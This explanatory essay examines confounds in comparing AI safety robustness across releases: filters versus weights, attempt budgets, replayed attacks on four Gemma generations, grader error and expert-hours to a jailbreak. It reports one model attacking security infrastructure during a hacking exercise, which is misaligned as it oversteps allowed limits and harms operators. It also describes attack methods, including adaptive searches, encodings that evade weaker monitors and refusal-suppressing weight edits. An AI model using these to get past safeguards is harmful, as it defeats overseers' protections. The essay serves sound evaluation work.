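# Confounds in comparing AI safety robustness across model releases

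## What a comparison between two releases measures

Developers of AI models often announce a new release with a claim such as "the new model is harder to jailbreak than the old one". A release here is a version of a model that a developer makes available under its own name or number. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help it should refuse, such as help making a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. The claim is nearly always based on a number, usually an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful goals that a grader counts as achieved, or of attempts that it counts as successful. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. The developer calls the new release more robust if its rate is lower than the old one's.

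In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company called Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had given a figure for one field. On the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Put the other way round, the share of requests that got past refusal fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold drop. (That is not quite an ASR, since a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer.) OpenAI credits new training techniques, and it may well be right. But the two percentages can't establish that on their own, because at least eight things can move a number of this kind:

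- the weights, meaning the learned numbers inside the model, which are what training changes
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message
- external classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them
- settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words, or how long the model thinks before it answers
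- the attacker, who may be a skilled person, a program that adapts to the model's answers, or just a fixed list of old prompts
- the attacker's budget, in attempts, calls to the model, expert hours or computing
- the set of harmful requests
- the grader

Some of these effects are large. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, attacked one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one automated method, which searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. They varied only details that another team might reasonably have set differently. The ASR was 85% with a common template for formatting the conversation and 77% with the template that the model's developer recommends. Rounding the weights to a lower precision lowered it to 71%. Leaving out the system message lowered it to 47%, though most people would probably have expected it to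 rise.

The number of attempts an attacker gets matters at least as much. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for prompt injection, an attack that diverts an AI agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate against the same model rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

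### The model and the deployed system

Of the eight items, only the weights are the model in the strict sense, but users always interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with its system prompt, filters, routing and settings. Routing can change which model answers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity requests, and when they do, Anthropic serves an answer from Opus 4.8, an older model. A researcher who tests Fable 5.2 on such requests may therefore be grading answers from Opus 4.8.

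Developers' announcements don't always separate the model's own robustness from the effect of its safeguards. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was a major improvement against prompt injection "in both its core performance and in the safeguards surrounding its use", which leaves open how much each contributed. For the later Opus 5, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet", which sounds like a remark about the model. Yet The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* points out that the most striking result for Opus 5, an attack success rate of zero, holds only with the product feature Auto Mode switched on. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and blocks dangerous actions before they run.

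A real improvement in the weights would change the model's disposition, meaning its tendency to behave in a certain way over a stated range of conditions. Philosophers often use fragility as an example. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, and it is still fragile inside a padded box, even though it would survive the fall there. An external classifier is like the padding, since it can make the whole system robust without changing the model's disposition.

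The definition needs its "stated range" because a model always runs under some settings, and none of them is a neutral condition that shows what the model is "really" like. We should therefore expect a spread like the one Beyer and colleagues found for one model. A claim about a disposition has to include its conditions, such as the languages, the kind of attacker, and whether there is a system prompt.

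Whether a comparison should be about the model's disposition or the deployed system depends on what the reader wants to know. Statisticians call the quantity someone is trying to estimate the "estimand", and different readers of the same safety claim want different estimands.

Somebody choosing a product wants to know how the deployed system behaves, including whether it refuses harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index explicitly for this reader. The company tests closed models through the developers' own endpoints. It runs open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) locally, without safety classifiers, since a motivated bad actor could do the same. The score combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. This design is sensible for a buyer, but an alignment researcher who read the table as a ranking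 of training methods would be comparing closed models tested with any safeguards built into their endpoints to open-weight models tested without safety classifiers.

A researcher who wants to know whether a training method changed a model's tendencies wants the filters off. OpenAI ran a test of this kind for Astra, checking whether a model stuck on a hard hacking exercise would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. In the tests that simulated the original benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI added that these figures describe behaviour without cyber safeguards and "not normal production use", and every such figure should carry a similar label.

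A regulator is likely to care most about what a determined person could get out of a release. Filters matter for a closed service, where the attacker can't remove them, but they matter little for open weights, where even the model's own refusals are weak protection. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of open-weight models, describes a technique that suppresses refusal by editing the weights, with no further training. It therefore treats the capabilities that remain after such tampering as a danger in their own right. When a regulator is assessing open weights, even a genuine disposition to refuse might be the wrong thing to measure.

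### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) give the fullest treatment of the problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They draw on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to quantify things they cannot observe directly. They argue that an ASR is an estimate, and that anyone comparing two ASRs should first write down what each one estimates.

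Their tool for this is a threat model with three parts. The first is the success criteria, *s*: an exact rule for which responses to a given request count as undesirable. The authors treat *s* as an oracle, something like the verdict of an ideal expert, for which the actual grader is only a stand-in. The second part is a distribution of goals, the whole population of harmful requests that the claim is about. The few hundred prompts in a test are a sample from it, or ought to be. The third part, the conditions, covers what the attacker knows and may spend, and whether the attacker develops the attack on the target itself or on some other model. One also needs a rule for turning the results of single attempts into success or failure on a goal. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, the estimand is

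α = Pr[ *s*( *L*(τ(*P*); φ), *P* ) = 1 ]

Here *P* is a request drawn from the distribution of goals, τ(*P*) is the same request after the attacker has reworked it, *L* is the system under attack, and φ is its settings, including the system prompt. The ASR estimates α. If any of these elements changes, α may change too, but the result will still be called an "attack success rate".

Chouldechova and colleagues then separate three kinds of claim, using an invented case in which one attack method succeeds 65% of the time against a system and another 40%. It is a descriptive claim that the first method succeeded more often in the attacks the team actually ran. It is an inferential claim, about the estimands, that the first method would also do better on requests the team never tried. It is an evaluative claim that the first method is superior, and this also requires the estimand to be a reasonable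 interpretation of "superior". A precise definition is not enough, since, as they note, one could define an undesirable response as any that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that flawlessly. "Harder to jailbreak" is an evaluative claim, but the results a developer publishes to support it are, in the first place, descriptive.

They argue that two conditions are together sufficient for the numbers to support the claim. One is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. In their example of a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three. Nobody would accept this as evidence for the new treatment, however many patients took part. They find that this mistake, which would be bizarre in medicine, is common in AI red teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Their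 main example is a published comparison of one attempt with the best of 392.

Comparing real releases at different numbers of attempts can reverse the result. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, passes on figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and the chance on one attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. Each comparison gives both models the same number of attempts, and both favour Opus 5. Comparing Opus 4.8's figure for one attempt with Opus 5's figure for 15 would make the newer model look four times worse.

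The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR has to be a sound measurement of its own estimand. A biased grader or a bad set of requests can undermine this. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a well-known jailbreak study that used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, on which the tested models were counted as failing between 31% and 52% of the time with no attack at all. Some of the prompts were questions like how to use dating apps successfully. In the political activities category, where the study had reported an especially high success rate against OpenAI's models, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A model that scores badly on such a set may just be giving helpful answers to acceptable requests.

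The framework does not cover everything called red teaming, as its authors acknowledge. If an expert finds one working way past a system's defences, that is worth knowing whatever the success rate. The framework also leaves open whether *L* should be the bare model or the whole deployed system. Either choice can give a coherent comparison, provided the conclusion is about the same one that was measured.

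### A toy case of confounding

Suppose a developer puts out Release A and later Release B, which has the same weights but adds an external classifier that blocks half of the model's harmful answers. A tester sends the same 200 harmful requests to both releases, once each, with the same attack, settings and grader. The attack succeeds on 80 requests against Release A and 40 against Release B, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 40% to 20%. The classifier caused the entire drop, and the model itself is as easy to jailbreak as before.

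| | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Release A | 40% | 20% |
| Weights of Release B | 40% | 20% |

The published comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells, the only two the tester has seen, so the weights and the classifier both change. Reading down either column would show that the weights made no difference. The classifier is a confound, which is a factor other than the one of interest that differs between the two sides of a comparison and also affects the outcome. It is a confound only for someone who wants to know about the weights, and the halving is still a real improvement for users of the product.

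A larger test would reduce noise but would not remove the confound. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 58%, and more prompts would narrow it. But even with 200,000 requests, the toy tester would have a very precise estimate of an effect that comes entirely from the filter.

A confound can also hide a change for the worse. If the weights of Release B had been easier to attack, with an ASR of 60% on their own, and the classifier had stopped two thirds of the successes, the published figures would again have been 40% and 20%. Something similar happened in autumn 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of variants of OpenAI's model that shared one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but had different safeguards. On a set of requests about evading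 biological screening, every variant with the production safeguards refused throughout. An early variant with the external classifiers off rarely refused, a weakness that the comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had not shown. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A tester with access only to the production variants would have recorded only refusals and noticed no change.

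Even when the model itself refuses, the refusal may not depend on the weights alone. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company flags as potentially high risk. Two testers could therefore get different refusal rates from the same weights if OpenAI had classified their accounts differently. A tester who sends hundreds of jailbreak attempts seems fairly likely to be flagged.

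When the weights and the filter both change, there may be no single answer to how much of the gain is due to the model. Suppose the new weights lower the ASR from 40% to 30% without the filter, and from 20% to 15% with it. If only the new release has the filter, the published drop is from 40% to 15%. The weights account for 10 points of that drop if they are changed first, and 5 points if the filter is added first. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the estimand concerns the model on its own or the model behind that particular filter.

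To separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new filter, someone has to test the old weights behind the new filter or the new weights with no filter. Any competent lab can do this when the weights are open. For a closed release, only the developer and outsiders to whom it gives special access, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, can run these tests. Everyone else can only compare the two releases as shipped, with both the weights and the filter changed.

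## Old attacks replayed on new models: four generations of Gemma

A tester who gets access to a new release often already has a collection of attacks that worked on the previous one, and reusing them takes little effort. Researchers call this a static attack, meaning that every model gets the same fixed set of prompts, whereas an adaptive attack changes in response to the tested model's answers. If somebody developed the fixed prompts against the older model, the newer one starts with an advantage unrelated to its training, even though giving both models the same prompts looks fair. Results from Google's Gemma models suggest that this advantage can be large enough to reverse a comparison.

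*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compares one model from each of four Gemma generations, released between 2024 and 2026. Gemma is open-weight, so Mitra could run all four models on the same hardware with the same settings, without a developer's filters or routing between the attacker and the model.

The attacks came from an evolutionary search, a program that improves attacks by trial and error. It starts from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and disguises them using six strategies and six text encodings. Each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm has a cell in a 288-cell grid. The program tries an attack on the target model, a grader scores the answer, and the program keeps the best attack so far in each cell. It then varies and recombines these attacks and tries the results. After 200 rounds of 50 attacks each, the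 grid's contents are that model's "archive". The grader is a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Mitra counts an attack as successful if the grader labels the answer as both non-refusing and harmful. The ASR is the share of archive entries that succeed.

Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different random seeds (numbers that fix the program's random choices), which gave 12 archives, and then replayed each archive on the other three models. As a baseline, Mitra also sent each model the 400 HarmBench requests with no disguise.

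| | Size (parameters) | ASR, plain requests | ASR, fresh search | Share not refused, fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

### What replay alone would have suggested

Nearly all the replayed attacks failed. Across all pairs of generations, between 1.4% and 7.9% of the attacks in an archive produced harmful content when replayed on a model other than the one used in the search. The range was 4.5% to 6.7% for replays on Gemma 3 and 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4.

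A tester in 2025 who replayed the Gemma 2 archives on Gemma 3 would have wrongly concluded that Gemma 3 was around three or four times harder to jailbreak. Those attacks succeed 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 and at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, but the fresh search succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on any other generation. A year later, the same procedure would have correctly shown that Gemma 4 was harder to jailbreak than Gemma 3, but it would have greatly overstated the improvement. The success rate of the Gemma 3 archives falls from 33.7% on Gemma 3 to 2.4% on Gemma 4, a fourteenfold drop, whereas the fresh searches show a drop of less than threefold.

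The reason is selection. The archive keeps the attacks that worked best on one model, and some of their success comes from quirks unique to that model. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each is vulnerable to a different random 1% of attacks. Mitra's search makes 10,000 attempts for 288 cells, or about 35 per cell. Even random guessing would then find a working attack for about 30% of the cells on the first model, and only 1% of those attacks would work on the second. The second model would look thirty times safer despite being equally robust.

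So an archive's success rate on its own target shouldn't be compared with its success rate on other models. It is fairer to compare two models that were not used to build the archive, but that comparison is weak because so few replays succeeded. Replays on Gemma 1 succeeded 4.7% to 7.9% of the time, about as often as replays on Gemma 3, although the two models were 12 points apart in the fresh searches. Mitra treats even the low figures for Gemma 4 as only indicative, because the differences between replays are small compared with the variation between seeds.

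Mitra also argues that static benchmarks "would miss the non-monotonic trajectory entirely", meaning the rise at Gemma 3 and the fall at Gemma 4. The baseline in the same study seems to contradict this. The 400 plain requests are a static test, and they got harmful answers from Gemma 3 about twice as often as from the others. They didn't show Gemma 4's advantage over the first two generations, but they did show that Gemma 3 was the weakest model, which the replayed Gemma 2 archives would not have done. Nobody had tuned the requests to any of the four models, so the problem with the replay seems to be the tuning to an older target more than the fixed list of prompts.

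Mitra has already revised the figures once. An earlier version of the study, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026), counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which produced the much higher fresh-search rates in the last column of the table. By the same measure, replays succeeded 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, which Mitra took as a sign that Gemma 4's safety gains "generalize" to attacks from earlier generations. A tester replaying the Gemma 2 archives would have seen little change, from 45.5% on Gemma 2 to 44.5% on Gemma 3, while the fresh-search rate rose to 68.7%.

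Most of those unrefused answers contained nothing harmful. According to the revised version, counting them exaggerated harmful success by a factor of two to three for fresh attacks and six to 16 for replayed ones. The correction didn't change the ranking of the four models, but it weakened the claim about Gemma 4. The low transfer of harmful attacks to Gemma 4 isn't very informative if they hardly transfer between any two generations.

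### How far to trust the fresh search

The fresh searches are a better guide than the replays, but still a rough one. Gemma 3 scored between 32.9% and 35.2% in all three runs, while Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. In the cybercrime category, Gemma 2 scored 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0% in runs that differed only by seed. Gemma 4's copyright results were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, so one run found a weakness that the other two missed. A longer search might well find more weaknesses, so the 12.3% figure is best read as what this program found in 10,000 attempts.

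Three runs per model also limit what a statistical test can show. All three Gemma 3 results are higher than all three Gemma 2 results, which is the clearest separation possible with three runs each. But there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups this completely, so a split this extreme would occur one time in ten even if the models did not differ (p = 0.10). The earlier version gave p = 0.030 for the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and described the test as a paired bootstrap. Mitra has since withdrawn that figure because it came from a programming error. A correct paired bootstrap wouldn't have helped much either. It repeatedly resamples the three observed differences, and when all three have the same sign, every resample does too, even if the differences are tiny.

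More seeds would show more firmly that these four models differ under this search, but not why. The models grow from 7 to 31 billion parameters across the generations, and from Gemma 3 on they accept images as well as text. Mitra's main hypothesis is that adding images disrupted the earlier safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best of all, so images can't be the whole explanation. Mitra lists other explanations that the data don't rule out, including that the mix of training data changed and that there may be more for the search to find in a more capable model. Testing the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which Google also released, would have helped separate the effects of size and generation.

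None of this rescues the replay. Whatever made Gemma 3 weaker, the fresh search found the weakness and the old attacks mostly didn't.

The grader is a bigger worry, since both methods depend on it. Mitra had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, re-grade 52 answers to top-scoring attacks. The two graders agreed on what was a refusal 96.2% of the time, but their agreement on what was harmful was only κ = 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probably overstates their disagreement, because the small grader had labelled 46 of the 52 answers harmful, and κ tends to be low when nearly everything falls into one class. The large grader confirmed 34 of the 46. The jump at Gemma 3 comes mainly from cybercrime, where the large grader confirmed 18 of 21, and misinformation, where it confirmed six of nine. I expect a better grader would shrink the jump somewhat but not remove it.

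### Defences that pass a static test

Security researchers have argued for years against reusing old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest recent case. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

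They tested defences rather than successive releases, and they warn that their rates are not comparable across defences. But one case resembles what happens between releases. Meta SecAlign is a defence that trains the model itself on examples of prompt injection, much as a developer might train the next release on attacks that beat the last one. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, had a reported success rate of 2% against it. An automated search for attacks on the defended model reached 96%.

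Nasr and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting fixed sets of attacks. Public sets are small, so a defence can easily end up fitted to them. Real attackers also look for something new, so the attacks that matter will always differ from those in the set. In Nasr and colleagues' experience, when a defence's only evidence is that it stops nearly every attack in a public test set, it often breaks more easily than most.

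An automated attack that adapts can also miss vulnerabilities. On a selected subset of their scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every case. The competition had more than 500 entrants, so the human and automated budgets were far from equal. Mitra's low figure for Gemma 4 may likewise understate how vulnerable the model is.

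### Safer models or older attacks?

Many published comparisons show newer models resisting jailbreaks better. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 published attack methods against four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a model family, and the researchers suggest that safety training has improved over time.

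The models may have become safer. But the team generated the attack prompts using Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini when a method needed a model to work on, partly to save money. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. So for methods that tune their prompts, those two models faced attacks built on them or on each other, and every later model faced replays. On Gemma, replaying attacks cut their success rate from between 12% and 34% to under 8%, even when the receiving model was the weaker one. A downward slope is roughly what we should expect whether or not the models got safer.

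Some of the 11 methods are fixed templates that need no tuning. They can still become less effective on newer models, because developers have had time to read the papers and train against them. Such training benefits the public, since many people who try to jailbreak a model presumably copy an attack from the internet. But resistance to these templates is much weaker evidence that a model would resist someone willing to develop a new attack.

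At least one bias works in the opposite direction and could make the trend understate the improvement in newer models' training. Huang and colleagues note that small models sometimes score well because they can't follow a complicated attack and produce something useless. Newer models, if more capable, would lose that accidental protection. A straightforward test would be to run every method afresh against each of the 12 targets and see how much of the slope remains.

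Attack success rates do not always fall with newer models, even when the attacks come from a fixed source. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plotted success rates against release date for 49 models from many developers, using Llama-3.1-8B to write all the attack prompts. Safety did not consistently improve with time, the spread between models widened, and some Qwen3 models did worse than their Qwen2.5 predecessors. JailMeter's trend covers two model families, and it would be rash to extend it to the whole field.

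The best evidence that some of the improvement is real comes from *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They ran 13 attack methods on ten models, and many of the methods rework their prompts in response to the target's answers. The average success rate was 59.2% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, and 16.8% against its o1-mini, from 2024. OpenAI's filters may account for some of that difference, since outsiders can reach both models only through its service. The attacks also succeeded far less often against some newer models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (23.6%), but not against DeepSeek-v3 (61.6%) or Qwen3-235B (61.8%).

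Xu and colleagues also measured transfer between models, and often found far more of it than there was on Gemma. They built prompts on four source models, sent them to three others, and divided the success rate on the target by the rate on the source. For the method whose prompts transferred best, the average success rate on the new targets was 43%, a little under half its rate on the sources. For three of the 13 methods the ratio was above 1, meaning the prompts succeeded more often on the targets than on the sources. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source is better defended than the target. Low success rates on the source probably raise the ratio too, since the method with the highest ratio, 2.62, succeeded only 2.5% of the time on one of its sources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replaying attacks built on a weak old model may therefore make a new one look more robust than it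 is, while replaying attacks built on a strong new model may make an old one look worse than a fresh attack would.

### Test prompts in the training data

Old tests can also become less informative because, once a test set is public, its harmful requests may end up in the training data of later models, whether or not the developer intends it. A model that learns to refuse only those requests will have a lower ASR, even though its disposition to refuse harmful requests in general has hardly changed. The lower ASR reflects a real improvement if the model learns to refuse harmful requests more generally.

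Xu and colleagues ran two checks on whether exposure to HarmBench, which came out in early 2024, could explain why newer models did better. In one, they wrote new harmful goals that overlap as little as possible with HarmBench. Two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, had been 40.2 points easier to attack on HarmBench than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the new goals the gap was 36.0 points, so the newer models kept most of their advantage.

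However, the result depends heavily on which models are included. The team tested nine models on both sets, four older and five newer. Averaged over all nine, the gap is about 15 points on HarmBench and about 6 on the new goals. That is a much larger proportional drop, though it could also mean that the new goals differ in difficulty in a way that affects older and newer models differently.

For the other check, Xu and colleagues trained the two older models on HarmBench to see whether exposure could make them as robust as the newer ones. The attack success rate fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new goals. The trained models still averaged 32.1% on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude that exposure helps, but that recent gains come primarily from better data, alignment and red teaming.

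I find this less reassuring than they do. Exposure closed more than two thirds of the gap, and the 32.1% comes from only one round of training of two small models. There is no reason to think a developer couldn't get further with the same data. The result also weakens the check with new goals, because if training on HarmBench protects a model almost as well on goals it has never seen, doing well on unseen goals can't show that the model was never trained on HarmBench.

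The data also appears to contain a copying error. The 13 success rates printed for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench are identical, one by one, to those printed for the retrained Qwen on the new goals, and the 26.1-point figure depends on these duplicated numbers. The paper also describes Qwen2.5-7B as older than HarmBench, but its own list of models dates it to 2024, the year HarmBench appeared, so one of the two supposedly unexposed models may have been exposed to the benchmark before the experiment began.

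## Expert hours to a jailbreak: the UK AI Security Institute's two models

One way to avoid the trouble with old prompts is to time how long a skilled person takes to break each release. The best-known result of this kind is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested advanced AI systems since 2023. The report compares two unnamed models released six months apart. On each one, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, in this case requests about biological misuse.

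| | Model A | Model B (six months later) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Kind of attack | publicly known | new and complex |
| Success rate of the attack | 98% | 89% |

The institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold rise in expert effort. The attack on Model B was less successful, and reaching 98% would presumably have taken longer, so on that count 40 is a little low. The kind of attack affects the comparison much more than this difference in success rates does.

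### An attack the testers already had

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave the same two times in a talk about two weeks before the report came out. Davies (2025) explained in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team broke Model A with "a public attack we already knew about". The 10 minutes are therefore roughly the time needed to fetch a known attack and check that it works, whereas the team spent the seven hours on Model B inventing one.

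If nobody had published that attack and the team had needed three and a half hours to invent one for Model A, the ratio would have been two instead of 40 for the same two models. The time would also have risen from minutes to hours if Model B's developer had only blocked the public attack, leaving the model as vulnerable as Model A to new ones. Developers do block known attacks, and the institute lists faster fixing of universal jailbreaks among the reasons for recent progress.

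The testers' experience biases the ratio in the other direction, because they had six more months of practice by the time they tested Model B. Davies says his team also comes up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Testers can try what they learn from one system on the next. With only the experience they had six months earlier, they might have needed much longer than seven hours on Model B, in which case 40 is an underestimate.

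The published figures don't show which effect is larger. A better comparison would have the same people attack both models in the same month, exclude known attacks, and also try the new attack used on Model B against Model A. The 10-minute figure is still valid as a warning about Model A, since real attackers can also read about public attacks, but the ratio is a poor guide to how much the models' dispositions differ.

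### One developer or two

The UK AI Security Institute never says whether one company made both models. It calls them "two leading systems" and, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, "two models released only six months apart". In the appendix to the full report, the institute explains that it does not label models or companies and did not set out to compare particular ones.

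The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is worded less carefully. It says the time needed to find a jailbreak rose "between model generations", which most readers would take to mean from a model to its successor, and calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement". Computer Weekly wrote that the rise took place "across multiple model generations", which implies a trend, though the comparison covered only two models.

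If the models came from different companies, part of the 40 is a difference between companies. That difference can be large. Davies says that the latest models from some providers take his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours, a tenfold gap with no passage of time at all. A 40-fold rise could then be a tenfold gap between companies and a fourfold improvement over six months. (This split is only an illustration, as nobody outside the institute and the companies has the data to make a real one.)

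The results for Model A and Model B may not describe the versions released to the public. The institute tested some models before their release, or with safeguards that differed from the public version, and it doesn't say whether this applies to either model.

### The model and its filters

An expert attacking a deployed system has to get past every layer of it, and the total time doesn't show how long each layer took. The institute credits the progress to safety training, real-time monitoring and quicker fixes. Davies also credits companies' investment, including in external classifiers. The 40-fold rise is therefore evidence about whole systems, and it is compatible with a large change in the model weights or none.

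On one model, the institute's experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Because both times are for the same model, the extra protection must have been specific to biology. It may have come from a biology classifier or extra training on biology, but it can't have come from a general disposition to refuse harmful requests. The institute adds that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without getting in the way of ordinary users. If the institute had timed its experts on another category, the ratio between Model A's time and Model B's might have been close to one.

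Filters can also hide a decline in the model's own safety, as they did in SecureBio's tests, and this may have happened to a lesser degree with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a report on the release's capabilities and safety tests (a "system card"), includes results for the model's own answers to biology prompts, without the monitors. On the most severe prompts, 95.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were safe, compared with 94.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol was also much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. With the same release, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output. An expert might well have needed longer to jailbreak the whole system with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model itself had become a bit more permissive.

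Newer releases are usually more capable, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness across the models the institute compared (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). The institute measured robustness using attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, and capability using scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Some researchers had expected capability alone to make models resistant, because a smarter model would recognize what an attacker was trying to do.

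That correlation is weak and imprecisely estimated. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 22 models and 1.8 million attempts for what appears to be the same competition. If all 22 models are in the plot, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be absent or fairly strong. The plot also mixes models from six providers, whose safeguards differ for reasons unrelated to capability.

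Greater capability can make a deployed system easier to attack. The institute's example is an attacker who talks to the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A developer who deploys a stronger model with the same monitor could introduce this weakness even if the new model is no more willing to help attackers than the old one.

### What an expert hour measures

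Despite all this, expert time has two advantages over the success rate of a fixed set of prompts. The expert adapts to the target, and the hours spent measure how much effort an attacker needs, which a percentage on a test set does not. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and describes its aim as making attackers "spend considerable time and effort" to find them.

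The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to find a jailbreak, and nobody has established that the ratio between two models would be the same for novices. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

The number of expert hours needed for a jailbreak also depends on the experts' tools. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refuses, they use a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complies. An expert can try far more prompts in an hour with such a tool than by typing, so if a team improves its tools between two tests, the hours from those tests are not directly comparable.

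The difference could also be partly luck. The institute gives one time for each model, and the time to find a jailbreak probably varies a lot between attempts. If we assume for simplicity that a search is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, then with one search per model, an observed ratio of 42 (seven hours over 10 minutes) has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to about 1,600. The interval shouldn't be taken literally, because applying a known attack is not a random search, but one search per model is still too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

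### Searches that end without a jailbreak

As models become harder to break, more searches will run out of time before anyone finds a jailbreak. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know that each of these patients survived for at least a certain number of months, and they call such an observation "censored". Survival analysis is a set of methods for using this partial information.

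Suppose five testers attack an old release and five others attack a new one, for at most 10 hours each. On the old release, they succeed after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 hours. On the new release, two succeed, after 4 and 6 hours, and three have not succeeded when their 10 hours run out. The size of the apparent improvement depends on how the comparison counts those three.

| Treatment of the unfinished searches | Old release, mean hours | New release, mean hours | Ratio |
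|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Count them as successes at 10 hours | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Survival analysis, constant chance per hour | 4 | 20 | 5 |

The last row divides the testers' total hours by the number of successes. For the new release, 40 hours and two successes give 20 hours per jailbreak. Leaving out the failures is the worst choice, since it discards the searches in which the new release held up best. But even the right method gives an imprecise estimate with only 10 searches. The estimated ratio is five, with an approximate 95% interval from about 1 to 26.

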